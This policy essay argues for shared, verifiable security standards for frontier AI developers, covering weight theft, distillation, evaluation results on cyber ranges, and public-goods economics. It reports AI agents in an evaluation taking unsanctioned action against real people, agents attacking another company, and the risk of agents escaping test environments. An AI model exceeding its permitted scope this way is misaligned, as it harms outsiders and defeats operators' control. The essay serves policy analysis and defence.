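# Shared, verifiable security standards for frontier AI developers as an answer to AI cyber-offence risk

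## The risk, and what a shared standard means

A shared security standard for frontier AI is one written set of security requirements that applies to several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models). Six of these developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A shared standard would add to the internal security controls that each frontier developer already designs, runs and judges by itself.

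Frontier models can now find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, in some tests without human help. This cyber-offence capability is as useful to a maintainer repairing software as to an intruder. But when a developer loses control of it, the people it harms may never have dealt with that developer.

### Three routes to harm

Anyone who steals a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model without the developer's safeguards (the refusals, filters and account monitoring that stop users from getting harmful help). The developer cannot recall the stolen copy or switch it off. The protection needed depends on the attacker, so the research organisation RAND grades security from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker it should stop. A slower substitute for theft is "adversarial distillation", which Meserole (2026) warned of in *The AI Security Landscape*,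 his testimony to a US House subcommittee as head of the Frontier Model Forum. In this method, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets the capabilities without the safeguards.

Many attackers don't need to steal a model, because developers sell access to their models. Meserole listed groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea that have used advanced AI agents for reconnaissance, intrusion and data theft, as well as relatively unskilled criminals who develop and sell AI-generated ransomware. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers combine penetration-testing software with cheap open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegal resellers'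 access to AI models. A developer can act against resellers by checking who its customers are and monitoring their accounts, but it can't control how people use weights that someone else has made public.

The remaining route needs no attacker. A model that can break into systems may do so during training, testing or customer use, if it goes beyond what its operators allow. Containment means the controls that keep it within permitted systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, and containment then has to provide most of the protection.

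These routes need different controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about preparing its model GPT-6 Astra, treats "cyber misuse and unauthorized model actions" as separate things to protect against, and theft is a third. A developer can guard its weights well and still run an insecure test environment, so a standard that covered only theft would miss much of the risk.

### How capable the models are

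In 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. AISI found that by 2025 they had started to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience. Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack chains many skills together, so AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work through.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so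 AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems after someone had gained access to the network.

AISI then built a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the models were told to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and had to find their own path to it.

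| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

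The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months on the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, automated endpoint protection was running but no person or AI was responding to alerts, one Windows defence against credential theft was off, and the software patches dated from before September. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking through the outer machines. Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can break in from outside, but much better evidence about what it can do once it has a foothold. The gap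 between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is probably still meaningful despite the router error, provided all three ran on the same faulty setup.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, drew a similarly limited conclusion. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. But he did not take the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

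Another evaluator, the testing firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, got less lopsided results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, which were built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed most of the challenges.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, before AISI published its Zero Energy result. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, a model reaches that level if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI's December findings supported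 the classification for both Astra models, as News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reported. An outside body had thus checked a developer's claim about what its model can do. Zero Energy does not test how well OpenAI guards the model's weights, so that claim needs separate evidence.

### How fast the capability grows

AISI also estimates how fast cyber capabilities are advancing. It uses a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a given reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon at 80% reliability was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 2.8 and 5.9 a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded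 both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend or an isolated break. The test suite is also becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and without an artificial cap on how much text a model may process, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

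Testifying in June 2026, before Astra, Meserole took a different view. He said the new capabilities "follow a longstanding trendline" and should have surprised nobody. He cited an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%. He also cited AI discoveries of previously unknown flaws in real software: one in 2024, then 15 by a Berkeley team and about 20 by Google in 2025.

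This is decent evidence that progress had a visible direction, but poor evidence of how fast it was. A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100, so it would hide an acceleration, and the counts of discovered flaws come from different teams working on different software.

Both accounts may be right. Suppose, for illustration, that a model must complete 32 independent steps with the same chance of success at each. At 93% per step, it finishes about one attempt in ten; at 98%, it finishes about half. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete the whole task. This fits AISI's view, as summarised in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that cyberattack skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. If so, any company that keeps up with the frontier will end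 up with this capability, whether or not it meant to build it, and a standard limited to developers who market security tools would be too narrow.

### From private policy to legal duty

"Shared" and "verifiable" are separate properties. A requirement is verifiable if a qualified outsider can establish from evidence whether the developer meets it. A requirement to "take appropriate measures to protect model weights" would be too vague to check even if every developer adopted it, whereas an outsider could check a precise rule that only one company follows.

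To see what changes between the possible arrangements, take an invented rule: *two people must approve any transfer of a frontier model's weights out of the systems that hold them.*

Under a private policy, the rule is in an internal document. The security team may enforce it strictly, but management may also waive it in the week before a launch, and no outsider would know the rule had existed.

Under a published policy, the company puts its rule on its website. Customers, journalists and governments can then compare the rule with what they can see of the company's conduct, but the company still writes the rule and decides what it means. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have already reached this step for cyber capability, since each has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)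 compares their thresholds, which differ a good deal. Meta's lowest cyber threshold is automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as full patching. Amazon's depends on how much the model helps a moderately skilled person, and Google DeepMind's depends on added harm "at severe scale".

The Zero Energy result comes close to Meta's threshold, though the old patches make this debatable. It cannot show whether Amazon's threshold was met, because AISI did not measure help to a human attacker. It also cannot show whether Google DeepMind's was met, because a simulation does not measure harm in the world. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that words such as "significant" require developers to use judgment, and that this subjectivity may make companies harder to compare.

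Under a common voluntary standard, several developers use the same text, with the same definitions of "transfer" and "approve". The definition of "approve" would cover whether two people on the same team can give approval and whether one of them can be the person asking. Outsiders can then compare companies. But each company still reports on itself and can leave when the rule becomes inconvenient.

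Under an audited standard, an outside auditor samples transfers from the logs, checks that each has two approvals, and perhaps tries to move a file with only one. This works only if developers keep logs that their own staff cannot edit undetected, so the prospect of an audit changes how people write the rule.

A legal duty extends the rule to every developer within the law's scope, including those that would never have signed up voluntarily. A public authority can demand the logs and penalise a breach, and a company can no longer withdraw just by announcing it.

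Real arrangements do not have to follow these steps in order. A law can require each developer to publish a policy and keep to it without setting any common requirements, and an auditor can check a company against its own promises. Each step also has drawbacks. Common requirements are slower to change than a private document, which is a serious problem when the capability in question may double in less than five months. An auditor who can see the defences could also leak them.

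### The question in dispute

Almost everyone accepts that developers need internal security, and they disagree less than one might expect about what it should include. Meserole argued that securing frontier AI mostly takes established practices such as access controls, penetration testing and continuous monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh making a similar point about ordinary British organisations. He wrote that the tools and standards that could protect them already exist, but that organisations must have them "implemented and assured" with new urgency.

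The debate is whether each frontier developer's internal security is enough to keep the risk to outsiders acceptably low, or whether developers also need common requirements that qualified outsiders can check. Some people might accept only part of the second option. They could want common requirements but think self-reporting is good enough, or want outside checks but let each company set its own rules.

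Help Net Security reported that Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Rules about how OpenAI stores its weights won't help against those models. Better security at the developers can hold back each new level of capability until others reproduce it. On AISI's figures for open-weight models, that gives defenders four to six months to patch. Better security can also keep the developers' own models from doing damage in the meantime.

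## Why one developer's security failure harms others

If attackers steal a model's weights, the developer loses part of its lead over competitors and some of its customers' trust. If the thieves then use the model to break into a hospital, the hospital also suffers losses, which the developer may never pay for. A developer that weighs only its own losses is likely to spend less on security than everyone affected would want. Economists have long studied this kind of problem, using city walls, airline baggage and computer networks as examples. Their results support a shared standard much more strongly under some conditions than under others.

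### Weakest links

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

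If several developers have equally capable models, keeping a dangerous capability from attackers is close to a weakest-link good, because attackers need only one copy. Other security work is closer to a best-shot good. For example, when one team finds a flaw in a web browser and its maker fixes it, every user benefits, and a second team that finds the same flaw adds nothing.

People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they can rely on others to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that this problem is much milder under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and worse under the best-shot rule, where the largest does. Under the weakest-link rule, people have less to gain from free riding because the smallest contributor also lowers their own benefit. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison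 and Hirshleifer, strongly confirmed this pattern in experiments where participants contributed in turn. Anyone who argues that AI security is only as strong as its weakest link therefore also has to explain why the weakest developer wouldn't improve for its own sake.

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models two parties who each choose how much effort to make, where the chance that the system works depends on the lower of the two efforts. Neither has any reason to exceed the other's effort, since the extra would not make the system more reliable. Each will match the other only up to the point where the cost of more effort would exceed the benefit. Any equal level of effort from zero up to the lower of those two points is stable. The best stable level therefore depends on the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost.

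As a hypothetical example, suppose that two developers each make effort *x*, that the chance of avoiding a theft is *x*/(1+*x*), and that avoiding it is worth 100 to each of them. Effort costs the first developer 1 per unit and the second developer 4. If the chance depended only on a developer's own effort, the first would choose 9 units, for a 90% chance, and the second would choose 4, for an 80% chance. Because the lower of the two efforts determines the chance, the best stable outcome is 80%.

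The two developers' combined benefit after costs is highest at about 5.3 units, which gives an 84% chance. Requiring that level of both would be better overall but would leave the second developer slightly worse off. This is a reason to expect the second developer, whose security most needs to improve, to resist the requirement.

The requirement would make much less difference if both developers had the same costs and benefits. Varian found that when parties are identical, the best stable outcome is also the best one for the group, however many parties there are. When costs differ, adding parties tends to make the system less reliable, because a newcomer may have the highest security costs.

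He also analysed the case where the parties move in turn and the second can see what the first has done. They reach the best stable outcome without any rule, because the first knows that the second will match it up to the second's own limit. Developers can't easily see each other's security, and they don't know each other's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analysed a weakest-link game in which each participant knows only its own costs, and even the best stable outcome was inefficient. Outside verification could therefore be useful even to developers that are willing to match their rivals, because it would give them reliable information about the security they need to match.

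### Two firms that can harm each other

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies firms that can pay to remove their own risk but not the risk that comes from others. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening its own passengers' bags doesn't protect the airline from a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. In 1988, a bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The bag had been checked in at Malta and reached the flight through Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport.

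In the two-firm version, an unprotected firm has a probability *p* of suffering a breach that starts with itself and a probability *q* of causing a breach at the other firm. Either kind of breach costs the victim *L*, and a second breach adds no further loss. A firm can pay *c* to remove the risk that starts with itself.

In this example, *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = 100 and *c* = 9. The table lists the first firm's expected cost, then the second's.

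| | Second firm invests | Second firm does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm invests** | 9 and 9 | 29 and 10 |
| **First firm does not invest** | 10 and 29 | 28 and 28 |

The 28% is the firm's own 10% risk plus 18%, which is the other firm's 20% risk counted only in the 90% of cases where the first firm has not already been breached.

If the second firm invests, investing lowers the first firm's expected cost from 10 to 9, so it invests too. If the second firm doesn't, investing would raise the first firm's expected cost from 28 to 29, so it doesn't either. In general, a firm invests if security costs less than *pL* = 10 when the other firm invests, but only if it costs less than *p*(1−*q*)*L* = 8 when the other doesn't. The threshold is lower because the firm may prevent its own breach and still suffer the same loss through the other firm, in which case its investment is wasted.

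If investing in security costs between 8 and 10, there are two stable outcomes, in which either both firms invest or neither does. At a cost of 9, the second outcome is about three times as expensive for both. A shared standard can move firms from the second outcome to the first. Once each firm is confident that the other will comply, neither gains by dropping out, so the standard needs very little enforcement. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, a fine of just over 1 would make investing at a cost of 9 worthwhile even for a firm whose rival did nothing.

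The incentives change if security costs more than 10. At a cost of 15, both firms would still be better off if both invested, since each would pay 15 instead of 28. But a firm could cut its own cost from 15 to 10 by dropping out while the other kept paying. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by not investing, whatever the other does. The only stable outcome is for neither to invest, and the fine needed to prevent this rises to just over 7. So a voluntary pledge may well hold for cheap measures, but expensive ones would need someone to enforce them.

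#### From two firms to several

These numbers suit airlines better than computer networks. A bomb that explodes on the airline's own plane and one that explodes after a transfer are separate events, so *q* can be larger than *p*. On a network, an infection has to start somewhere before it spreads, so Kunreuther and Heal require *q* to be at most *p*. If both are 0.1, the range of costs with two stable outcomes shrinks to between 9 and 10, which would make coordination a fairly minor problem for two firms.

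Each unprotected firm reduces the amount that other firms will pay for security, so the problem grows with the number of firms. Unlike a bomb, which can explode only once, an intruder who gets into one computer may reach all the others. In the network version of the model, a firm will pay at most *pL*, its expected loss from a direct breach, multiplied by (1−*q*) for each other unprotected firm, where *q* is the chance that a breach spreads from that firm. In a group of five, with *p* and *q* both at 0.1 and *L* at 100, a firm will pay up to 10 if the other four have invested, 8.1 if two of them have, and about 6.6 if none have. The amount approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

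Suppose protection costs 8 in this group of five. No firm would invest alone. But if two committed to investing, each of the other three would find it worthwhile to invest too, and the first two would then have no reason to withdraw. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give conditions for such tipping when the firms are not identical. If AI developers are in a similar position, a standard doesn't need everyone to agree at the start.

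It is unclear how closely AI developers' position resembles that of airlines. Airlines transfer baggage to each other, but AI developers don't, and breaking into one developer's network doesn't normally give an intruder access to another's. A security failure at one developer could still harm others through a shared supplier, an attack that uses a stolen model, or a political reaction against the whole industry. Nobody has a good estimate of the probability that a failure would spread in any of these ways, and it might be small.

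Some evidence suggests that developers adjust their precautions to each other's. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic has allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is understandable, since one developer's restraint achieves less after a rival has made the capability available. But if several developers follow the same rule, one careless company can weaken precautions across the industry.

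Mengesha also cites experiments in which participants had to contribute enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when participants did not know the threshold for catastrophe, even among those who preferred to cooperate. It is hard to know how far these laboratory results apply to companies with lawyers and regulators. Still, developers currently use different thresholds for dangerous cyber capability, and agreeing on one might help each predict when the others will act.

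### Losses to outsiders

In the two-firm model, the firms harm only each other, so they could in principle solve the problem by agreement. This no longer holds if a breach also harms people outside the industry. Suppose a breach originating at either firm causes outsiders a loss of 300. If each unprotected firm has a 10% chance of such a breach, the expected loss to outsiders is 30 per unprotected firm.

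If both firms had to pay for protection, each would be willing to pay up to 28 to avoid its own losses. Counting outsiders' losses too, protection is worth up to 58 per firm. If it costs 40, the firms could still agree to do nothing, even with perfect coordination and complete trust. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of building codes. A building collapse can cause economic disruption well beyond the owner's losses, and the owner may not consider that disruption when deciding how strongly to build.

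Counting outsiders also changes the earlier example with *x* units of effort. Suppose avoiding a theft is worth 800 to them, on top of the 100 it is worth to each developer. The best level of effort then rises from 5.3 to about 13, which gives a 93% chance of avoiding the theft. Even the more careful developer would have chosen less effort than that, so a standard that required only the best current practice in the industry could still be too weak.

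Harm to others seems a better argument for shared AI security standards than coordination. It relies on developers' failures harming people whose losses they don't count, and doesn't require that developers be able to breach each other. But its strength depends on the size of those losses, and the 300 and 800 used here are invented. If software makers and hospitals could prevent the same harm more cheaply, some of the money should go to them instead.

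Liability is another way to make developers take others' losses into account. In the two-firm case, a firm that had to pay for the damage it caused the other would spend up to 30 on security. But causation is hard to prove. In the Lockerbie case, investigators needed many months of forensic work to determine which bag had caused the crash and where it had come from. A hospital would have to show that its attackers used a particular developer's stolen model, even though that model may have been running on the attackers' own machines.

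Varian also found a problem with strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In a weakest-link system, this can remove the other party's reason to take care, because that party expects compensation if things go wrong. He showed that a negligence rule works better. Under that rule, a court sets a level of due care, and only a party that falls below it has to pay. The level also gives everyone an obvious point to converge on when many levels of effort would be stable.

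A hospital can't control how a developer stores its weights, so Varian's objection to strict liability is weaker in this case, though the hospital can still patch its own systems. In either case, courts could use a written security standard to decide what due care means. That would make liability more workable, so governments don't necessarily have to choose between standards and liability.

### Five developers

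Suppose five equally capable developers each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. The chance that all five avoid theft is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance of at least one theft. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable estimates of the real risk.

| Yearly risk at each developer | Chance of at least one theft |
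|---|---|
| All five at 10% | 41% |
| One at 1%, four at 10% | 35% |
| Four at 1%, one at 10% | 14% |
| All five at 3% | 14% |
| All five at 3%, plus a 2% chance of a shared failure | 16% |

If one developer cuts its own risk to a tenth, the total risk falls by only six percentage points. If all five make a smaller improvement, to 3% each, the total falls by 27 points. The total risk is about the same with four excellent developers and one careless one as with five good ones.

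Assuming that the risks are independent may overstate how much one developer reduces the total risk by improving alone. Skilled attackers may compare all five developers and concentrate on the easiest. If they attack only that one, the total risk stays at 10% until all five have improved to 3%, when it falls to 3%. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these two cases, because they don't know exactly how good each developer's defences are.

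#### Which models matter

Assuming that all five developers are equally capable strengthens the case for a shared standard. If only one developer had a model worth stealing, the security of the other four would not affect the risk from theft. That developer could cut the risk from 10% to 1% by itself, and the remaining argument for a standard would be that the developer might not consider outsiders' losses when deciding how well to protect its model.

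A useful test is whether a stolen model would let attackers do more than the best model they can already download. If three of the five developers have models that meet this test, the chance of at least one theft among them is 27%. Which developers have such models also changes. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of AISI's cyber ranges, and an OpenAI model was the first to finish the next, so rules written only for the current leader could be out of date within months.

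#### A common standard can create a common flaw

If every developer follows the same rules, several may buy the same product or repeat the same mistake. An attacker who finds the flaw can then use it against all of them. If this adds a 2% yearly chance of a failure that affects all five developers, the total risk rises from 14% to 16%. The yearly chance of a shared failure would have to be about 31% to cancel the whole benefit of the standard.

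This calculation may understate the problem, because it counts one theft and five thefts as the same event. The average number of developers that lose their weights each year shows a much larger proportional increase, from 0.15 to about 0.25. The difference may not matter much for theft, because thieves who have one model gain little from four more of the same quality. This fits Kunreuther and Heal's assumption that further breaches add no damage.

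The objection matters more for containment. If five developers test their models in the same kind of isolated environment and it has a flaw, agents from all five could get out, and each could do separate damage. The objection is therefore strongest against a rule that requires one particular design. A rule that specifies what the environment must withstand, but lets developers choose the design, carries less of this risk.

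### Open-weight models and distillation

Open-weight models are the most serious challenge to the argument so far. Attackers don't have to steal a model if they can download one that is nearly as good. Uren (2026), writing in Lawfare's security newsletter, argued that advances in open-weight models make the debate about Mythos moot. In his reading, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer think powerful offensive capabilities can be limited to benign users.

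Whether he is right depends on how far behind the open models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two of them with earlier closed models. On tasks that each test a single cyber skill, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step corporate network range, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

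The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the cyber gap at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits. A separate estimate by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, uses the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete.

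| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Single-skill cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated corporate network | almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average for general capability since January 2026, so the later cyber figure doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind. AISI didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models, so its estimate probably overstates the gap slightly. It also warns that its result can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

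Single benchmarks can give a very different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for real flaws. The October estimate puts more weight on building exploits, so it is the better guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

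On these figures, Uren's conclusion is too strong for now. If open models match GPT-6 Astra four to seven months after OpenAI announced it in September 2026, they will do so between January and April 2027. OpenAI's security can't prevent that, but it can affect whether attackers get the capability sooner.

The five-developer calculation then needs a shorter period. If open models take six months to catch up with a new level of capability, only a theft within those six months gives the thief a capability that isn't otherwise available. At a steady yearly risk of 10% per developer, five developers have a 23% chance of at least one theft in that time, and at 3% they have a 7% chance. A standard that lowers the yearly risk from 10% to 3% still cuts the chance of a theft by about two thirds, but the reduction is 16 percentage points instead of the 27 over a full year.

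The earlier thieves take the weights, the longer their head start. They gain six months if they take the weights on the day of release, but only one if they take them in the fifth month. The head start is longest if they steal a finished model before release, when no customer can use it yet. A standard that applied only from the launch date would miss the period when theft is most harmful.

#### How distillation gets around weight security

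A rival can also narrow the gap by adversarial distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of prompts, often collected in violation of the developer's terms of service. Even perfect protection of the stronger model's weights would not stop this, because the rival doesn't need them.

Meserole told Congress that distillation compounds the threat in two ways. It helps foreign rivals build capabilities that state-linked attackers can use, and when someone publishes the weights of a distilled model, any criminal can run it without safeguards. He said that efforts to secure US critical infrastructure will be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, but the technical point doesn't depend on that interest.

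Distillation also has a weakest-link problem, because a rival that loses its accounts at one developer can open new ones at another whose model is good enough to learn from. Rules about weight storage don't prevent this, so a standard would have to cover how developers check customers and look for accounts that collect answers on a large scale.

Distillation may also be a poor way to copy the most dangerous skills. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with them. But The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading US models, and suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A plausible reason is that when a developer's safeguards block requests for exploits, rivals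 have few such answers to train on. If so, stronger safeguards would slow both direct misuse and the spread of the capability.

### What a delay is worth

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. These defenders can use a stronger tool than the attackers have to look for flaws, and fix them before the attackers catch up.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, concludes in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser, which Anthropic says is more than were reported from all sources in any single month of 2025. Mozilla classed 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months,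 according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Mozilla has a capable security team and can send updates directly to its users. Many other organisations have to wait for their suppliers, test each update and find a time to switch their systems off. Suppose attackers get a new capability six months after defenders do. An organisation that needs two months to find and fix its flaws will finish with four months to spare, while one that needs nine months will be exposed for three months.

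If thieves cut the delay to one month, the first organisation is exposed for one month and the second for eight. Better security at the developer helps both by lengthening the delay, but the first benefits only up to two months and the second up to nine. For an organisation that never fixes the flaws, a longer delay only postpones the attack.

Attackers often don't have to wait for a better model to find a flaw, because the patch that fixes it shows them where to look. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them without help. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code.

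Open-weight models can already write some working exploits. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in the source code but not yet sent them to users. For this kind of attack, better protection of closed models gives slow organisations very little extra time. If a hospital installs a fix seven months after its publication, attackers may have close to seven months to exploit the flaw, however well OpenAI guards its weights. The hospital would gain more from installing fixes sooner.

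Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be particularly vulnerable. Skilled attackers used to consider many of them not worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. These operators are also the least able to use a few months of warning, so a delay would have to help them mostly through their software suppliers.

Open models are useful to defenders too, which makes the harm from faster spread harder to judge. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's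 argument applies better to a company with its own engineers than to a small hospital.

Even Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks may be long enough for a software maker to fix a few serious flaws, but not for most of the software's users to install the fixes.

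The spread of open-weight models matters much less for containment. If a developer's own agent breaks into a company's systems during a test, the company suffers the damage that day, regardless of when someone else publishes a similar model. Only the developer could have kept the agent inside the test environment.

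## How developers' own security has performed

A developer knows its own systems better than any outsider. It can change a control in days, without waiting for other companies to agree on a rule, and it can keep its defences secret from attackers. It also has a commercial reason to protect its model weights, because stolen weights would give a rival the result of very expensive work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that AI labs already have strong reasons to move safely, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

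A motivated company can improve its security quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April 2026 the company's security team judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. A standards body would probably have taken longer to organise these changes.

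These incentives are weaker where outsiders bear most of the loss, for example when an agent being tested breaks into someone else's server. This suggests that developers will guard their weights better than the boundaries of their test environments. The incidents of 2026 provide a rough check on this prediction.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework under which the company describes a dangerous level of capability in advance, tests whether a model has reached it, and promises stronger protection if it has.

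OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI must then have security controls that meet its "High standard", safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what protection would be enough, which it had not done as of April 2025.

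OpenAI makes these decisions internally. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 text better structured than its predecessor, but objects that its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force because OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and honest people could disagree widely about how much evidence that takes.

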